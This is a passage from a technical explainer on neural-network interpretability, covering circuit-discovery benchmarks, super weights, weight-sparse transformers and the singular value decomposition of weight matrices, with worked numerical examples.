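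They propose an alternative called compactness. For each circuit size, it measures the share of examples on which the circuit still prefers the base answer to the counterfactual one, then averages these shares over sizes on a logarithmic scale. Examples with large margins count no more than those with small ones, and the logarithmic scale gives small circuits much more weight.

### Gradients, patching and masks compared

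In the original benchmark results, attribution patching with integrated gradients did best on average. Activation patching, which measures each edge's effect exactly, was less reliable. On the indirect-object task, activation patching had a CMD of 0.02 for GPT-2 small but 0.49 for Qwen-2.5 0.5B, where the integrated-gradients method scored 0.02. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit. Activation patching scored 0.28 at separating the circuit's edges from the rest, while guessing should score about 0.5 and the best gradient method scored 0.81.

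Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons why patching didn't come first. It was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and it measures each edge separately, which may not predict what happens when many edges are missing. The benchmark's mask method, which Li and Janson developed, does consider many edges together, but it didn't come first either, so accounting for joint effects was not enough by itself to produce the best circuits.

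Three teams submitted eight circuit methods to a competition later in 2025, and the best method depended on the measure. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that averaging the scores of several existing methods gave the strongest CPR results. Another team did especially well on CMD by discarding edges whose effect was positive in some samples and negative in others.

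Matryoshka Attribution then took first place on the benchmark's public leaderboard, which uses a secret test set. Its edge rankings averaged 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. These are the averages for component rankings on the validation set:

| Method | CPR | Compactness | Passes through the model per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.46 | 0.15 | 100–1,000 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 | 1,000–10,000 |
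| Activation patching (noising) | 1.15 | 0.41 | 63,000–144,000 |
| Mask with a penalty on size | 1.48 | 0.31 | 3,000 |
| Matryoshka, learning switched off | 1.33 | 0.47 | 500 |
| Matryoshka | 2.06 | 0.48 | 500 |

With learning switched off, Matryoshka performs almost the same as integrated gradients, which fits the result about its first training step. Learning raises CPR by more than half but barely changes compactness, so it mostly helps to find circuits that favour the right answer more strongly and does little to shrink the circuit needed to get it.

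The contrast is sharper for edges, which the leaderboard result is based on. On the validation set, Matryoshka had a CPR of 6.59, compared with 1.61 for ten-step integrated gradients, but its compactness was lower, at 0.83 against 0.94. Choosing small budgets more often during training raised compactness above 0.9 and still gave a CPR of 6.29. A CPR of 6 means that, averaged over sizes, the circuits favor the right answer about six times as strongly as the full model. They therefore isolate what promotes an answer well, but don't accurately describe how the model balances the evidence for and against it.

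Matryoshka also trains on the logit difference that CPR measures, which gives it an advantage over gradient methods. This advantage can't explain its whole lead, because an older mask method with the same training target reached only 2.53 on edges.

The methods' component rankings differ mainly on MLPs. Arora and colleagues found that the weaker gradient methods' rankings clearly differed from Matryoshka's on MLP blocks but not on attention heads. Activation patching, the mask methods and the stronger gradient methods gave rankings closer to Matryoshka's. For these tasks, there is more reason to doubt a simple gradient method's list of important MLPs than its list of important heads.

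Two other findings suggest that a single ranking is a reasonable summary. When Arora and colleagues trained separate masks for different circuit sizes, the smaller sets were almost entirely contained in the larger ones, although nothing in the training required this. The average overlap was 97% for one mask method and 90% for another. Rankings also carried over between related tasks. In Llama, the same two attention heads ranked near the top for addition, subtraction and a task about months.

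Arora and colleagues also applied the method to the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning and traced a behaviour learned in fine-tuning to about 1% of the weights.

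## Can a single weight explain anything?

Weight times gradient gives every weight a score for a decision, but a high score doesn't make a weight a good explanation of that decision. For a weight to be a good explanation, deleting it should change the output on this input but change little on most other inputs, and someone should be able to describe its role briefly.

In the small network, the weight of 5 connects the second input to unit 2. On x = (2, −1), deleting this weight lowers the score from 3 to −2, which reverses the decision. When the second input is zero, as in (2, 0), deleting it changes nothing. If the second input is usually zero, this weight passes all three tests, and its role is to carry the second input to the rival's unit.

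### The super weight

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that deleting one particular weight from Llama-7B ruins the model. They call it a super weight. Deleting the 7,000 largest other weights, some of them larger than the super weight, did very little:

| Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.1% | 5.67 |
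| Without the 7,000 largest other weights | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| Without the super weight | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Without the super weight, but with its spike restored | 50.1% | 721 |

The "spike" in the last row is an enormous activation that the super weight helps to create. The weight sits in the output matrix of an early MLP, where it multiplies a hidden activation that is already large and writes the result to one coordinate of the residual stream. The spike stays in the stream through all the later layers, at the same size and position regardless of the prompt. Deleting the weight shrinks the spike by 75%. Restoring the spike without the weight recovered less than half of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in other ways.

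Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicts "cold" with a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top prediction is "the", at 9.0%. The weight is necessary for predicting "cold" here, but deleting it does similar damage to text on any subject, so it explains the model's general ability to write rather than this particular prediction.

*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) confirms the damage in five models. Deleting the weights that Yu and colleagues had listed raised perplexity by orders of magnitude in each model. In OLMo-7B it rose about 4,400-fold, yet accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. Super weights are therefore not strictly necessary for every decision, since a badly damaged model can still often pick the best of four answers.

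Subramanian and colleagues deleted weights chosen by size alone in five other models and found no measurable effect. Those models may still have super weights, because Yu and colleagues had found theirs by looking for activation spikes rather than by size. In OLMo-1B, the same nine weights produced the largest spikes on all 1,000 texts tested, which is further evidence that such weights are not specific to an input.

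A super weight may still have a role we can describe. In many language models, attention heads attend heavily to the first token even when it carries little meaning, a pattern known as an attention sink. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced the sink in Llama-2-7B to neuron 7890 in an early MLP layer. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so attention doesn't average its vector with others, and the unusual vector that results strongly activates the neuron. The neuron writes mainly to a few coordinates of the residual stream, including 2533, and the resulting spike causes later heads to attend to the first token.

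Yu and colleagues list the connection from neuron 7890 to coordinate 2533 as that model's super weight. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) adds that normalisation turns tokens with such spikes into nearly the same vector, whatever the token was. So the weight appears to help give heads a fixed place to attend. This role is real but generic, and the weight still fails the second test.

### Training a model with few weights

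Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, instead trained models in which most weights are exactly zero. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero. The share they kept usually fell from 100% to its target over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many of them.

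The models learned to write Python code. Gao and colleagues tested them on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they used a learned mask to find a small circuit, replacing everything outside it with average values. The circuits consisted of individual neurons, attention channels, and reads from or writes to the stream, joined by single nonzero weights. On average, they were about 16 times smaller than the circuits in a dense model (one without forced zeros) that predicted text equally well.

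The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it selects the matching mark.

A second circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 connections, determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text and checks whether the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The full model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This result supports the explanation more strongly than the circuit's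 small size does, because the error had not been used to find the circuit. However, the circuits were among the simplest, and each took a researcher about a day to work out.

The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and use as dense models of similar ability, in large part because graphics chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. Making a model sparser without changing its total size also makes it worse at predicting text, but increasing the total size while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both prediction and interpretability. As of November 2026, Barez and colleagues still describe it as a challenge to keep such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

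Circuits can also mislead. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained small sparse models on children's stories and mostly reproduced the finding that such models have smaller circuits. Drori then ran the same kind of mask search on a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "when" after a sentence about a girl and "is" after one about a boy. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate, although there was no reason for the full model to behave that way. A search that can remove so many parts can build a new mechanism from the ones that remain. Drori attributes the problem to the search rather than to sparse training, so one way to avoid it is to leave the model whole and study one weight at a time.

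### Describing weights automatically

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, did this for samples of nonzero MLP weights in four models. For each weight, their procedure has three steps:

1. Delete the weight, run the model on a body of text, and find the positions where its predictions change most.
2. Show those positions, with eight tokens of context on either side, to a language model. It writes up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess at the rule for where the weight matters.
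3. Score each function and keep the best.

Scoring tests both halves of the guess. With the weight deleted everywhere, they restore it only where the function is true and measure how much of the damage this undoes, which they call recovery. They then restore it only where the function is false, which gives a second figure, the inverse. The score is

score = the smaller of recovery and (1 − inverse).

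Suppose deleting a weight raises the model's loss by 0.0010. Restoring it only where the function is true leaves 0.0001 of that increase, so recovery is 0.9. Restoring it only where the function is false leaves 0.0008, so the inverse recovery is 0.2 and the score is 0.8. A weight passes if it scores at least 0.75 and the function is true at no more than half of all positions. That limit rules out a function that is always true, but it is a loose version of "changes little on most other inputs".

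One weight in the Python model got a nearly perfect score from a function that checks whether the current token is "import" or "from". Most of the functions were this simple, checking one token or its immediate neighbour.

A function might fit only the text that it was written from, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also scored it on new text. The strictest test requires a high average over ten new samples, reliably above what an uninterpretable weight would get. These are the shares of nonzero weights that passed:

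| Model | Original text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, children's stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, children's stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives 12–31% for the sparse models, which matches none of these columns. A separate conference abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which are the figures for one new sample. The strictest test best indicates how many weights have a reliable description, and by that test the sparse figures are about 10% and 15%.

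The fairest comparison is between the two models trained on children's stories, because Python code may be easier to describe. Of these two, the sparse model has a pass rate about six times the dense model's. The exact percentages are less reliable, because using a different language model to write the functions changed the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

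Some weights may fail only because the functions can't express their role. One weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when the function could check only the current token, and 0.83 when it could also check up to eight earlier ones. A function of this kind can't test whether a phrase refers to a person, for example. Even a perfect function shows only where a weight matters, not what the weight does there.

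Still, single weights can reveal detail that a neuron's overall behaviour hides. One neuron in the sparse story model responds to verbs of speech such as "whispered". Among its 20 most influential input weights, six raise its activity on such verbs, three lower it on verbs of thought such as "believed", and others respond to commas or to single words. Not all of these descriptions passed the test individually.

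### Why ordinary weights resist description

Gao and colleagues suggest that a dense model approximates a much larger sparse network using fewer dimensions. This is called superposition, where a layer stores features as overlapping directions so that it can hold more features than it has dimensions. Each weight would then contribute a little to many features. Consistent with this, deleting a single weight raised the loss by at least 0.0001 far less often in the dense models than in the sparse ones. About a quarter of the weights that met this threshold in the sparse models had reliable descriptions. Sets of weights can still be informative, but they can be very large. Matryoshka Attribution linked a fine-tuned behaviour to roughly 1% of weights, which would be ten million weights in a billion-parameter model.

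There is also a problem that better descriptions can't solve. The residual stream has no preferred axes, so the same model can be written with entirely different weights. The small network shows how. Suppose an earlier layer supplies x, and we rotate that layer's output using the matrix Q with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The input x = (2, −1) becomes (2, 1). If we rotate each row of W in the same way, the rows become (1.8, 2.4) and (−1.6, 6.2), and the hidden units compute what they did before:

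- unit 1: 1.8 × 2 + 2.4 × 1 = 6
- unit 2: −1.6 × 2 + 6.2 × 1 = 3

The score is still 3, and the two versions agree on every other input too. But deleting single weights gives different results:

| Position in W | Original weight | Score without it | Rotated weight | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 3 | −3 | 1.8 | −0.6 |
| Top right | 0 | 3 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Bottom left | 4 | 6 | −1.6 | −0.2 |
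| Bottom right | 5 | −2 | 6.2 | 6 |

The bottom-right weight is necessary for the decision in the original version, but removing it in the rotated version doubles the score. Both versions compute the same function, so the difference comes only from the choice of coordinates.

The general rule takes one line. If h is the stream as a row vector and W is a matrix that reads it, then replacing h with hQ and W with QᵀW gives

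(hQ)(QᵀW) = hW,

because QQᵀ is the identity matrix for any rotation. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) confirms this numerically, with errors of around 10⁻¹⁴. In a whole transformer, normalisation by the root mean square doesn't interfere, as *ARO* (2026) sets out, because a rotation leaves the length of a vector unchanged. Any learned gains must first go into the neighbouring weights.

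Neurons don't have this problem. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) notes that with a smooth function such as GELU, an MLP's neurons can be reordered but not mixed without changing the network's output. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* finds that neurons in dense models give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, which learn a new set of features from the activations. But an MLP weight connects a neuron to a coordinate of the residual stream, and the stream's coordinates are not fixed.

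Even the super weight depends on the coordinates. Rotating Llama's stream could spread that one large number over thousands of smaller ones, and the model would produce exactly the same text without depending on any single weight. Training evidently favours some coordinates over others, or the super weight would not exist. Forcing most weights to be zero restricts the choice of coordinates much more, because almost any rotation would make many of those zeros nonzero, just as rotation turned the 0 in W into 2.4.

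In a dense model, a better unit of analysis is one that rotates with the stream. Unit 1 reads the direction (3, 0) in the original coordinates and (1.8, 2.4) in the rotated ones. In both, the direction has length 3 and its dot product with the input is 6.

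## Singular directions of a weight matrix

The singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites a matrix as a sum of terms. Each term takes the input's component along one direction, scales it, and outputs the result along one direction of the output space. If the residual stream is rotated, the directions rotate with it. Standard software computes the SVD from the weights alone, without data or additional training. The evidence is mixed on whether networks actually work in terms of these directions.

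### Read, scale and write

The decomposition of a matrix W is

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

and its effect on an input x is

Wx = σ₁(v₁ · x)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ · x)u₂ + …

Each v is a read direction and each u is a write direction, all of length 1. The dot product v · x measures how much of the input lies along v. The singular value σ, which is never negative, is the strength of the term. The read directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the write directions. The terms are ordered from strongest to weakest, so v₁ is the direction that W stretches most, v₂ is the one it stretches most among those perpendicular to v₁, and so on. A singular direction is one such term, made up of a read direction, a write direction and their strength.

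In the small network, W has rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) and therefore two singular directions. This is what they do on x = (2, −1):

| | Stronger direction | Weaker direction |
|---|---|---|
| Strength σ | 6.71 | 2.24 |
| Read direction v | (1, 1)/√2 | (1, −1)/√2 |
| Write direction u | (1, 3)/√10 | (3, −1)/√10 |
| Amount read, v · x | 0.71 | 2.12 |
| Vector written | (1.5, 4.5) | (4.5, −1.5) |
| Contribution to the score | −3 | +6 |

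The written vectors add up to the hidden activations, (6, 3), and the contributions add up to the score of 3. One direction is three times as strong as the other, but x has a component three times as large along the weaker one, so the two vectors are equally long. The stronger direction mostly adds to unit 2, which supports the rival, while the weaker one raises unit 1 and lowers unit 2. The network therefore gives the chosen answer because of its weaker direction.

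Deleting the weaker direction leaves (1.5, 4.5), which lowers the score to −3 and flips the decision. Deleting the stronger one leaves (4.5, −1.5). ReLU then turns −1.5 into 0, so the score is 4.5 instead of the 6 expected from addition. An MLP's output matrix doesn't have this complication, because its output is added directly to the residual stream and no nonlinear function acts on it until a later layer.

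The other input, x′ = (1, −1), lies entirely along the weaker read direction, so the stronger one contributes nothing. Rotating the coordinates, however, doesn't change the contributions. In the rotated version of the network from the previous section, the read directions rotate along with x, so every v · x stays the same and the contributions for x are still −3 and +6.

### Choosing a matrix to decompose

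In a transformer, the usual candidates are an attention head's QK and OV matrices and an MLP's input and output matrices. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, split both heads and MLPs into singular directions, on the ground that one component may perform several functions. A singular direction has a different meaning in each matrix:

| Matrix | What one singular direction does | Directions per matrix in GPT-2 medium |
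|---|---|---|
| QK | Matches a direction at the attending position with one at the attended position | 64 |
| OV | Reads a direction at the attended position and writes one at the attending position | 64 |
| MLP input | Reads a direction in the stream and writes a pattern across the neurons | 1,024 |
| MLP output | Reads a pattern across the neurons and writes a direction in the stream | 1,024 |

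The model stores the factors of the QK and OV matrices separately. In GPT-2, a head's value matrix W_V compresses each stream vector to 64 numbers, and its output matrix W_O expands them again. No nonlinear function acts on the 64 numbers, so we could mix them with any invertible matrix M and undo the mixing afterwards:

(W_O M⁻¹)(M W_V) = W_O W_V.

The head would behave exactly as before. But M can stretch as well as rotate, so it could completely change the singular directions of W_V while leaving those of the product the same. This is why researchers decompose the product. The same argument applies to the query and key matrices, but many current models use rotary position encoding. It rotates queries and keys by amounts that depend on their positions, so a head has a different QK matrix for each distance between tokens.

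Manvi and Tajreen (2026) ran into the problem with single matrices in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*. They compared directions from the weights of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model, with its layers' outputs on real text. Directions from the raw value matrices failed their tests, as did those from the MLP matrix whose output the gate scales. Both kinds passed when Manvi and Tajreen instead decomposed an estimate of the combined map, for example the MLP matrix multiplied by the gate's average activations.

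### Themes in GPT-2's directions

In 2022, Beren Millidge and Sid Black decomposed the OV and MLP matrices of GPT-2 models and projected the singular vectors onto the vocabulary, as Dar and colleagues had done with neurons. Many directions gave lists of related words, while directions from random matrices showed no themes. One head in GPT-2 medium had separate directions for writing, recordings and newspapers. Changing the sign of both u and v leaves the term unchanged, so each direction has two ends, and these sometimes had opposite themes, such as fire and ice.

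Millidge and Black labelled 960 directions by hand, 40 from each of the 24 MLP input matrices in GPT-2 medium. They accepted a direction if roughly 70–80% of its top words fitted one theme, and they accepted a larger share in deeper layers. They then had GPT-3 label the first 30 directions of every MLP matrix in three sizes of GPT-2. GPT-3 found a theme in about 70–80% of these directions overall, and the share rose from 40–50% in the early layers to 80–90% in the late ones.

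These percentages are rough. GPT-3 tended to invent themes for unrelated words, and a second prompt that checked its answers only partly corrected this. Weaker directions were harder to interpret by hand, but GPT-3's success rate stayed level across the first 30 directions. The strongest direction in a matrix usually only separated common words from rare ones.

Millidge and Black also edited the model by subtracting single terms σuvᵀ from a weight matrix. Removing a head's "fire" direction made the word "fire" less likely after a prompt that called for it, and had a larger effect than removing other directions. Removing an "ice" direction from the same head made "fire" more likely. The word lists therefore predicted whether "fire" would become more or less likely. But removing one direction rarely changed the model's overall behavior, because many layers contribute to the same word.

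Interpreting a direction by its word list assumes that what the direction writes reaches the output more or less unchanged. Manvi and Tajreen tested this by adding write directions to Gemma's residual stream and comparing the resulting change in the logits with the vocabulary projection. In the final layer, the rank correlation was about 0.91 for MLP directions and 0.75 for attention directions. For MLPs in the first six layers, it was between −0.03 and 0.07. The lists therefore predict a direction's effect on the logits well late in the network but hardly at all for early MLPs, whose output mostly serves as input to other layers. This may partly explain why Millidge and Black found fewer themes in early layers.

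### Directions in image models

A convolutional layer must be written as a matrix before it can be decomposed. Each filter applies the same weights to small patches of the input at every position. In *The SVD of Convolutional Weights*, Praggastis, Brown and colleagues (2022) flatten each filter into one row, so a layer with d filters, each covering k × k positions in c channels, becomes a d × ck² matrix that acts on one flattened patch at a time. The alternative is a much larger matrix that acts on the whole image at once. For the second layer of VGG-16, the compact matrix has 64 singular values and the larger one has 3.2 million, mostly because the larger matrix repeats the same filters at every position.

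Praggastis and colleagues measured the signal in each direction, σ(v · patch), and averaged it over all the patches in an image. They linked a direction to a class if its signal passed a threshold on most of that class's images. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, some directions in the second layer responded to all ten digits, while others responded to areas of black background. The strongest directions in a later layer corresponded to recognisable shapes, including an S-curve and a figure eight. This evidence is mostly visual and shows which images excite a direction, but a direction can respond to a class without affecting the network's answer.

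Brown, who co-wrote the paper, later reported that the strongest direction was systematically harder to interpret than the rest. In VGG-16, it tended to respond to a fur-like texture that many classes share, much as the strongest directions in GPT-2 respond to common words. In both models, the largest singular value seems to correspond to a common feature, which does little to explain a single decision.

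*From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) provides better causal evidence. The paper studies CLIP, which places images and text in a shared space, so a direction in its image network can be compared with phrases. It decomposes the OV matrices in the last four layers and describes each write direction as a weighted sum of a few phrases. For one direction, these were "pink red", "red telephone" and other phrases about red.

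They then used the descriptions to fix a known fault. The Waterbirds dataset shows birds against backgrounds that don't match their habitats, which misleads classifiers that rely on the background. A language model read the descriptions and picked out the directions concerned with backgrounds, and Gentile and colleagues set the singular values of those directions to zero:

| Edit | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
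|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Remove as many random directions | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Remove whole heads, chosen from their activations | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Remove background directions | 82.7% | 70.6% |

The descriptions came from the weights alone, yet they predicted what removing the directions would do, which is good evidence that they were meaningful. However, removing whole heads gave most of the same gain, and splitting the heads into directions added only 0.9 points overall and 2.6 on the worst group. Using the same method to boost directions relevant to a task raised accuracy on three other datasets by a point or less.

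When Gentile and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on flowers, pets or birds, the heads' write directions barely moved. When they decomposed the difference between the old and new weights, most of the resulting directions had descriptions that fitted the new task, such as "alpine flowers".

### When weak directions matter

A singular value measures how strongly a matrix responds to an input along the read direction, but not how often such inputs occur or how large they are. In the small network, the direction with the smaller singular value decides the answer. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) examines whether directions with small singular values also matter in BERT, Pythia and Llama models.

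They began with what chance would produce. The singular values of a large m × n matrix of random numbers, with m no larger than n, fall between

s(1 − √(m/n)) and s(1 + √(m/n)),

where s depends on the size of the entries. An MLP matrix four times as wide as the stream has m/n = 1/4, so at random its singular values would lie between 0.5s and 1.5s. A value outside that range is a sign of training. Staats and colleagues found such values at both ends in several kinds of matrix. The read directions that went with them, including the weak ones, also tended to line up with the main directions in which the layer's inputs vary.

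To test whether these directions mattered, they sorted each matrix's singular values into ten equal groups by size and removed one group at a time. Removing the largest tenth of Pythia's singular values always did a lot of damage. In the MLP matrices, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing groups from the middle. A small learned value can carry information because it shrinks the output along one direction relative to the others.

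Staats and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning hardly affected the final accuracy, but removing them afterwards reduced it sharply. They conclude that fine-tuning relies on the small values. The difference may also arise because fine-tuning lets the model compensate for values removed beforehand. The final version of *Small Singular Values Matter* (2025) reports that the smallest tenth can be the third most influential of the ten groups after fine-tuning. An analysis that keeps only a matrix's strongest directions, as compression methods do, could therefore discard the directions that a decision depends on.

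Manvi and Tajreen object to decomposing whole matrices. They cut Gemma's matrices into blocks of columns, decomposed each block, and measured how much of a layer's actual output lay along the resulting directions. For the MLP output matrix in layer 12, the average direction from a block captured 12.2 percentage points more of the output's squared length than a random direction did. The average direction from the whole matrix captured only 1.5 points more than a random direction.

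The comparison shows that the blocks share a few dominant write directions, but not that the whole-matrix directions miss them. With the default settings, each MLP output matrix supplies 36 directions. Directions from a whole matrix are perpendicular, so together 36 of them can capture at most 100% of the output, an average of 2.8% each. Their actual average of 1.5% means that together they captured more than half of the output, in a space with 2,304 dimensions. Thirty-six directions can average 12.2% only if they overlap heavily and the measure counts the same part of the output several times.

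### Directions that are not unique

Xue and Andrzejak (2026), in *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, treat the singular directions of MLP matrices as working parts called detector-effector units. The detector is a singular vector that picks up a pattern in the input and controls how strongly the paired effector vector writes to the output. They measure how much each unit directly contributes to a prediction. On GPT-2 models, they report finding the main pathways orders of magnitude faster than methods that first train a second model to interpret the original one. They also argue that these units are more faithful because the units come directly from the weights.

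The speed is a real advantage, but the argument about faithfulness is weaker than it seems, because the terms of infinitely many other decompositions also add up exactly to the original matrix. For example, the small network's W is exactly the sum of two terms, each containing the row for one hidden unit. The SVD differs from other decompositions in that its directions are perpendicular on both sides, but a network need not use perpendicular directions.

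Sometimes the SVD itself doesn't have a single answer. If two singular values are equal, one can rotate the two read directions within their plane and the two write directions by the same angle, and the sum stays the same. Only the plane is then well defined. Values that are merely close make the directions unstable:

- The matrix with rows (1.01, 0) and (0, 1) has read directions (1, 0) and (0, 1).
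- The matrix with rows (1, 0.01) and (0.01, 1) has read directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2.

The two matrices differ by at most 0.01 in every entry, but their singular directions differ by 45 degrees. If someone described the first matrix's two directions in words, a tiny amount of further training could make both descriptions wrong.

Praggastis and colleagues reply that exact ties don't occur in practice. In the GPT-2 heads that Millidge and Black studied, the 64 singular values were also fairly well spaced. This is reassuring for heads and for the strongest directions of larger matrices, but less so for an MLP matrix with a thousand or more singular values, many of which must lie close to their neighbours. In such a matrix, it is safer to describe neighbouring directions as a group than individually.

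### More features than directions

A matrix can't have more singular directions than it has rows or columns. A layer in superposition stores more features than that, so the SVD can't give each feature its own direction. Suppose a matrix reads three features equally strongly, and their directions lie 120 degrees apart in a plane. Its two singular values are both 1.22, so any perpendicular pair of directions in that plane is a valid pair of singular read directions. No such pair can match more than one of the three features. Methods that learn an overcomplete set of pieces (more pieces than dimensions) try to avoid this limit.

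Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) give the most developed reply in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*. They argue that the stream may hold many overlapping features, but a single head needs only some of them, and training can keep those apart. They trained a toy network to store 20 features in 10 dimensions. Without an attention head, the features settled into ten pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. They then added a head that had to attend whenever one particular feature was present at the attending position and another at the attended position. Those two features became perpendicular to all the others and lined up with the strongest singular direction of the QK matrix. In a larger version with 100 features in 50 dimensions, all 20 pairs of features that the head needed lined up with singular directions.

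They also prove a result for the case of one pair. If feature f at the attending position and feature g at the attended one should trigger attention, training produces a rank-one QK matrix with singular vectors

u ∝ F⁻¹f and v ∝ G⁻¹g,

where F is the sum of wwᵀ over the directions w of all the features at the attending position, and G is the same sum at the attended one. If the features spread evenly in all directions, F and G are multiples of the identity, and the singular vectors match the features exactly. If the features crowd together, the singular vectors tilt away from the crowded directions. Franco and colleagues estimated how uneven the features in GPT-2 are and made their toy features almost as uneven. The average cosine similarity between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75, which still allows an angle of about 41 degrees.

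Nobody knows a real model's true features in advance, so the evidence has to be indirect. If the features a head uses line up with its singular directions, a few directions should supply most of the attention score. Franco and colleagues found this concentration in Pythia-160M, in many of the heads that take part in the indirect-object task. The largest contributions often came from directions with small singular values. When they rotated the singular vectors at random and kept the singular values fixed, the concentration disappeared. This shows that the concentration depends on the particular singular directions and would not appear with just any set of perpendicular directions.

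They also report that one to four directions were typically enough to reach the full score. That figure is weaker evidence because, as in Oskin's count of 53 components, positive and negative contributions can cancel. The test with random rotations avoids this problem because it used the contributions' absolute values.

The reply answers only part of the objection. When a toy head needed more features than it had dimensions, most singular directions still matched a feature, but the least important features shared directions. The theory also covers only QK matrices, where Millidge and Black had much less success reading directions as words. They suspected that QK matrices deal more with syntax than with meaning. For example, a direction that detects a repeated name could match a feature perfectly and still produce a meaningless word list.

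### Rescaling a hidden unit

Singular directions survive a rotation of the stream, but they don't survive a change in the scale of a hidden unit. In the small network, we can double the top row of W to (6, 0) and halve unit 1's output weight from 1 to 0.5. ReLU passes the doubling through and the output weight cancels it, so the score is the same on every input. The singular directions are different:

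| On x = (2, −1) | Original network | Rescaled network |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values | 6.71 and 2.24 | 7.91 and 3.79 |
| Stronger read direction | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.88, 0.47) |
| Contribution of the stronger direction | −3 | −4.19 |
| Contribution of the weaker direction | +6 | +7.19 |
| Score without the stronger direction | 4.5 | 2.56 |
| Score without the weaker direction | −3 | −4.19 |
| Contributions of units 1 and 2 | +6 and −3 | +6 and −3 |

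Both sets of contributions add up to 3, and the network's behaviour gives no reason to prefer either set. Deleting directions doesn't help us choose between them, because the results of deletion change too. The hidden units' own contributions, however, stay the same.

This rescaling leaves the network's output unchanged for ReLU, but not for smoother functions such as GELU, where doubling the input doesn't double the output. It also works in gated MLPs, where the output of one of the two input matrices doesn't pass through the nonlinear function, so we can double any of that matrix's rows and halve the matching output weights. Merging the gains of a normalisation step into the next matrix, as Gentile and colleagues do, also changes that matrix's singular directions.

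One remedy is to agree on a scale, for instance by rescaling every hidden unit until its output weights have length 1. In the small network, this rule selects the original version, with contributions of −3 and +6. But a different rule, such as giving every row of W the same length, would generally give different directions, so the result still depends partly on a convention. The scale of the numbers inside a head doesn't affect its QK and OV matrices, because rescaling those numbers is a special case of mixing them with M, which cancels in the product.

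## Following one prediction through singular directions

A matrix has the same singular directions on every prompt. To explain one output with them, we need to know which directions were active on that prompt and which earlier components wrote along them. Researchers have taken this furthest with the QK matrix, which determines where an attention head attends. Let a be the residual stream vector at the attending position and b the vector at the attended one. The head's raw attention score is then a sum with one term per singular direction:

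score = σ₁(u₁ · a)(v₁ · b) + σ₂(u₂ · a)(v₂ · b) + …

A term is large only if each token has a large projection onto its side of the direction. The stream is also the sum of what earlier components added to it, so each term can be split further by component.

The small network's matrix W can stand in for a QK matrix. Take a = (1, −1) and b = (2, −1). The score is 3, and the two singular directions supply −3 and +6, as they did for the decision score. Now suppose that two earlier components wrote b between them, with component A adding (1, 1) and component B adding (1, −2):

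| Written by | Along the stronger direction | Along the weaker direction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component A | −6 | 0 | −6 |
| Component B | +3 | +6 | +9 |
| Both | −3 | +6 | 3 |

The largest positive entry is B's contribution along the weaker direction. A real head has 64 or more directions and often comes after hundreds of other components, so the practical problem is deciding which entries matter.

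### Channels between heads

The first approach used only the weights. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, studied pairs of heads in GPT-2 small that Wang and colleagues had already found to interact on the indirect-object task. They measured how well an earlier head's OV matrix W₁ feeds a later head's matrix W₂ with the composition score, which Elhage and colleagues had introduced:

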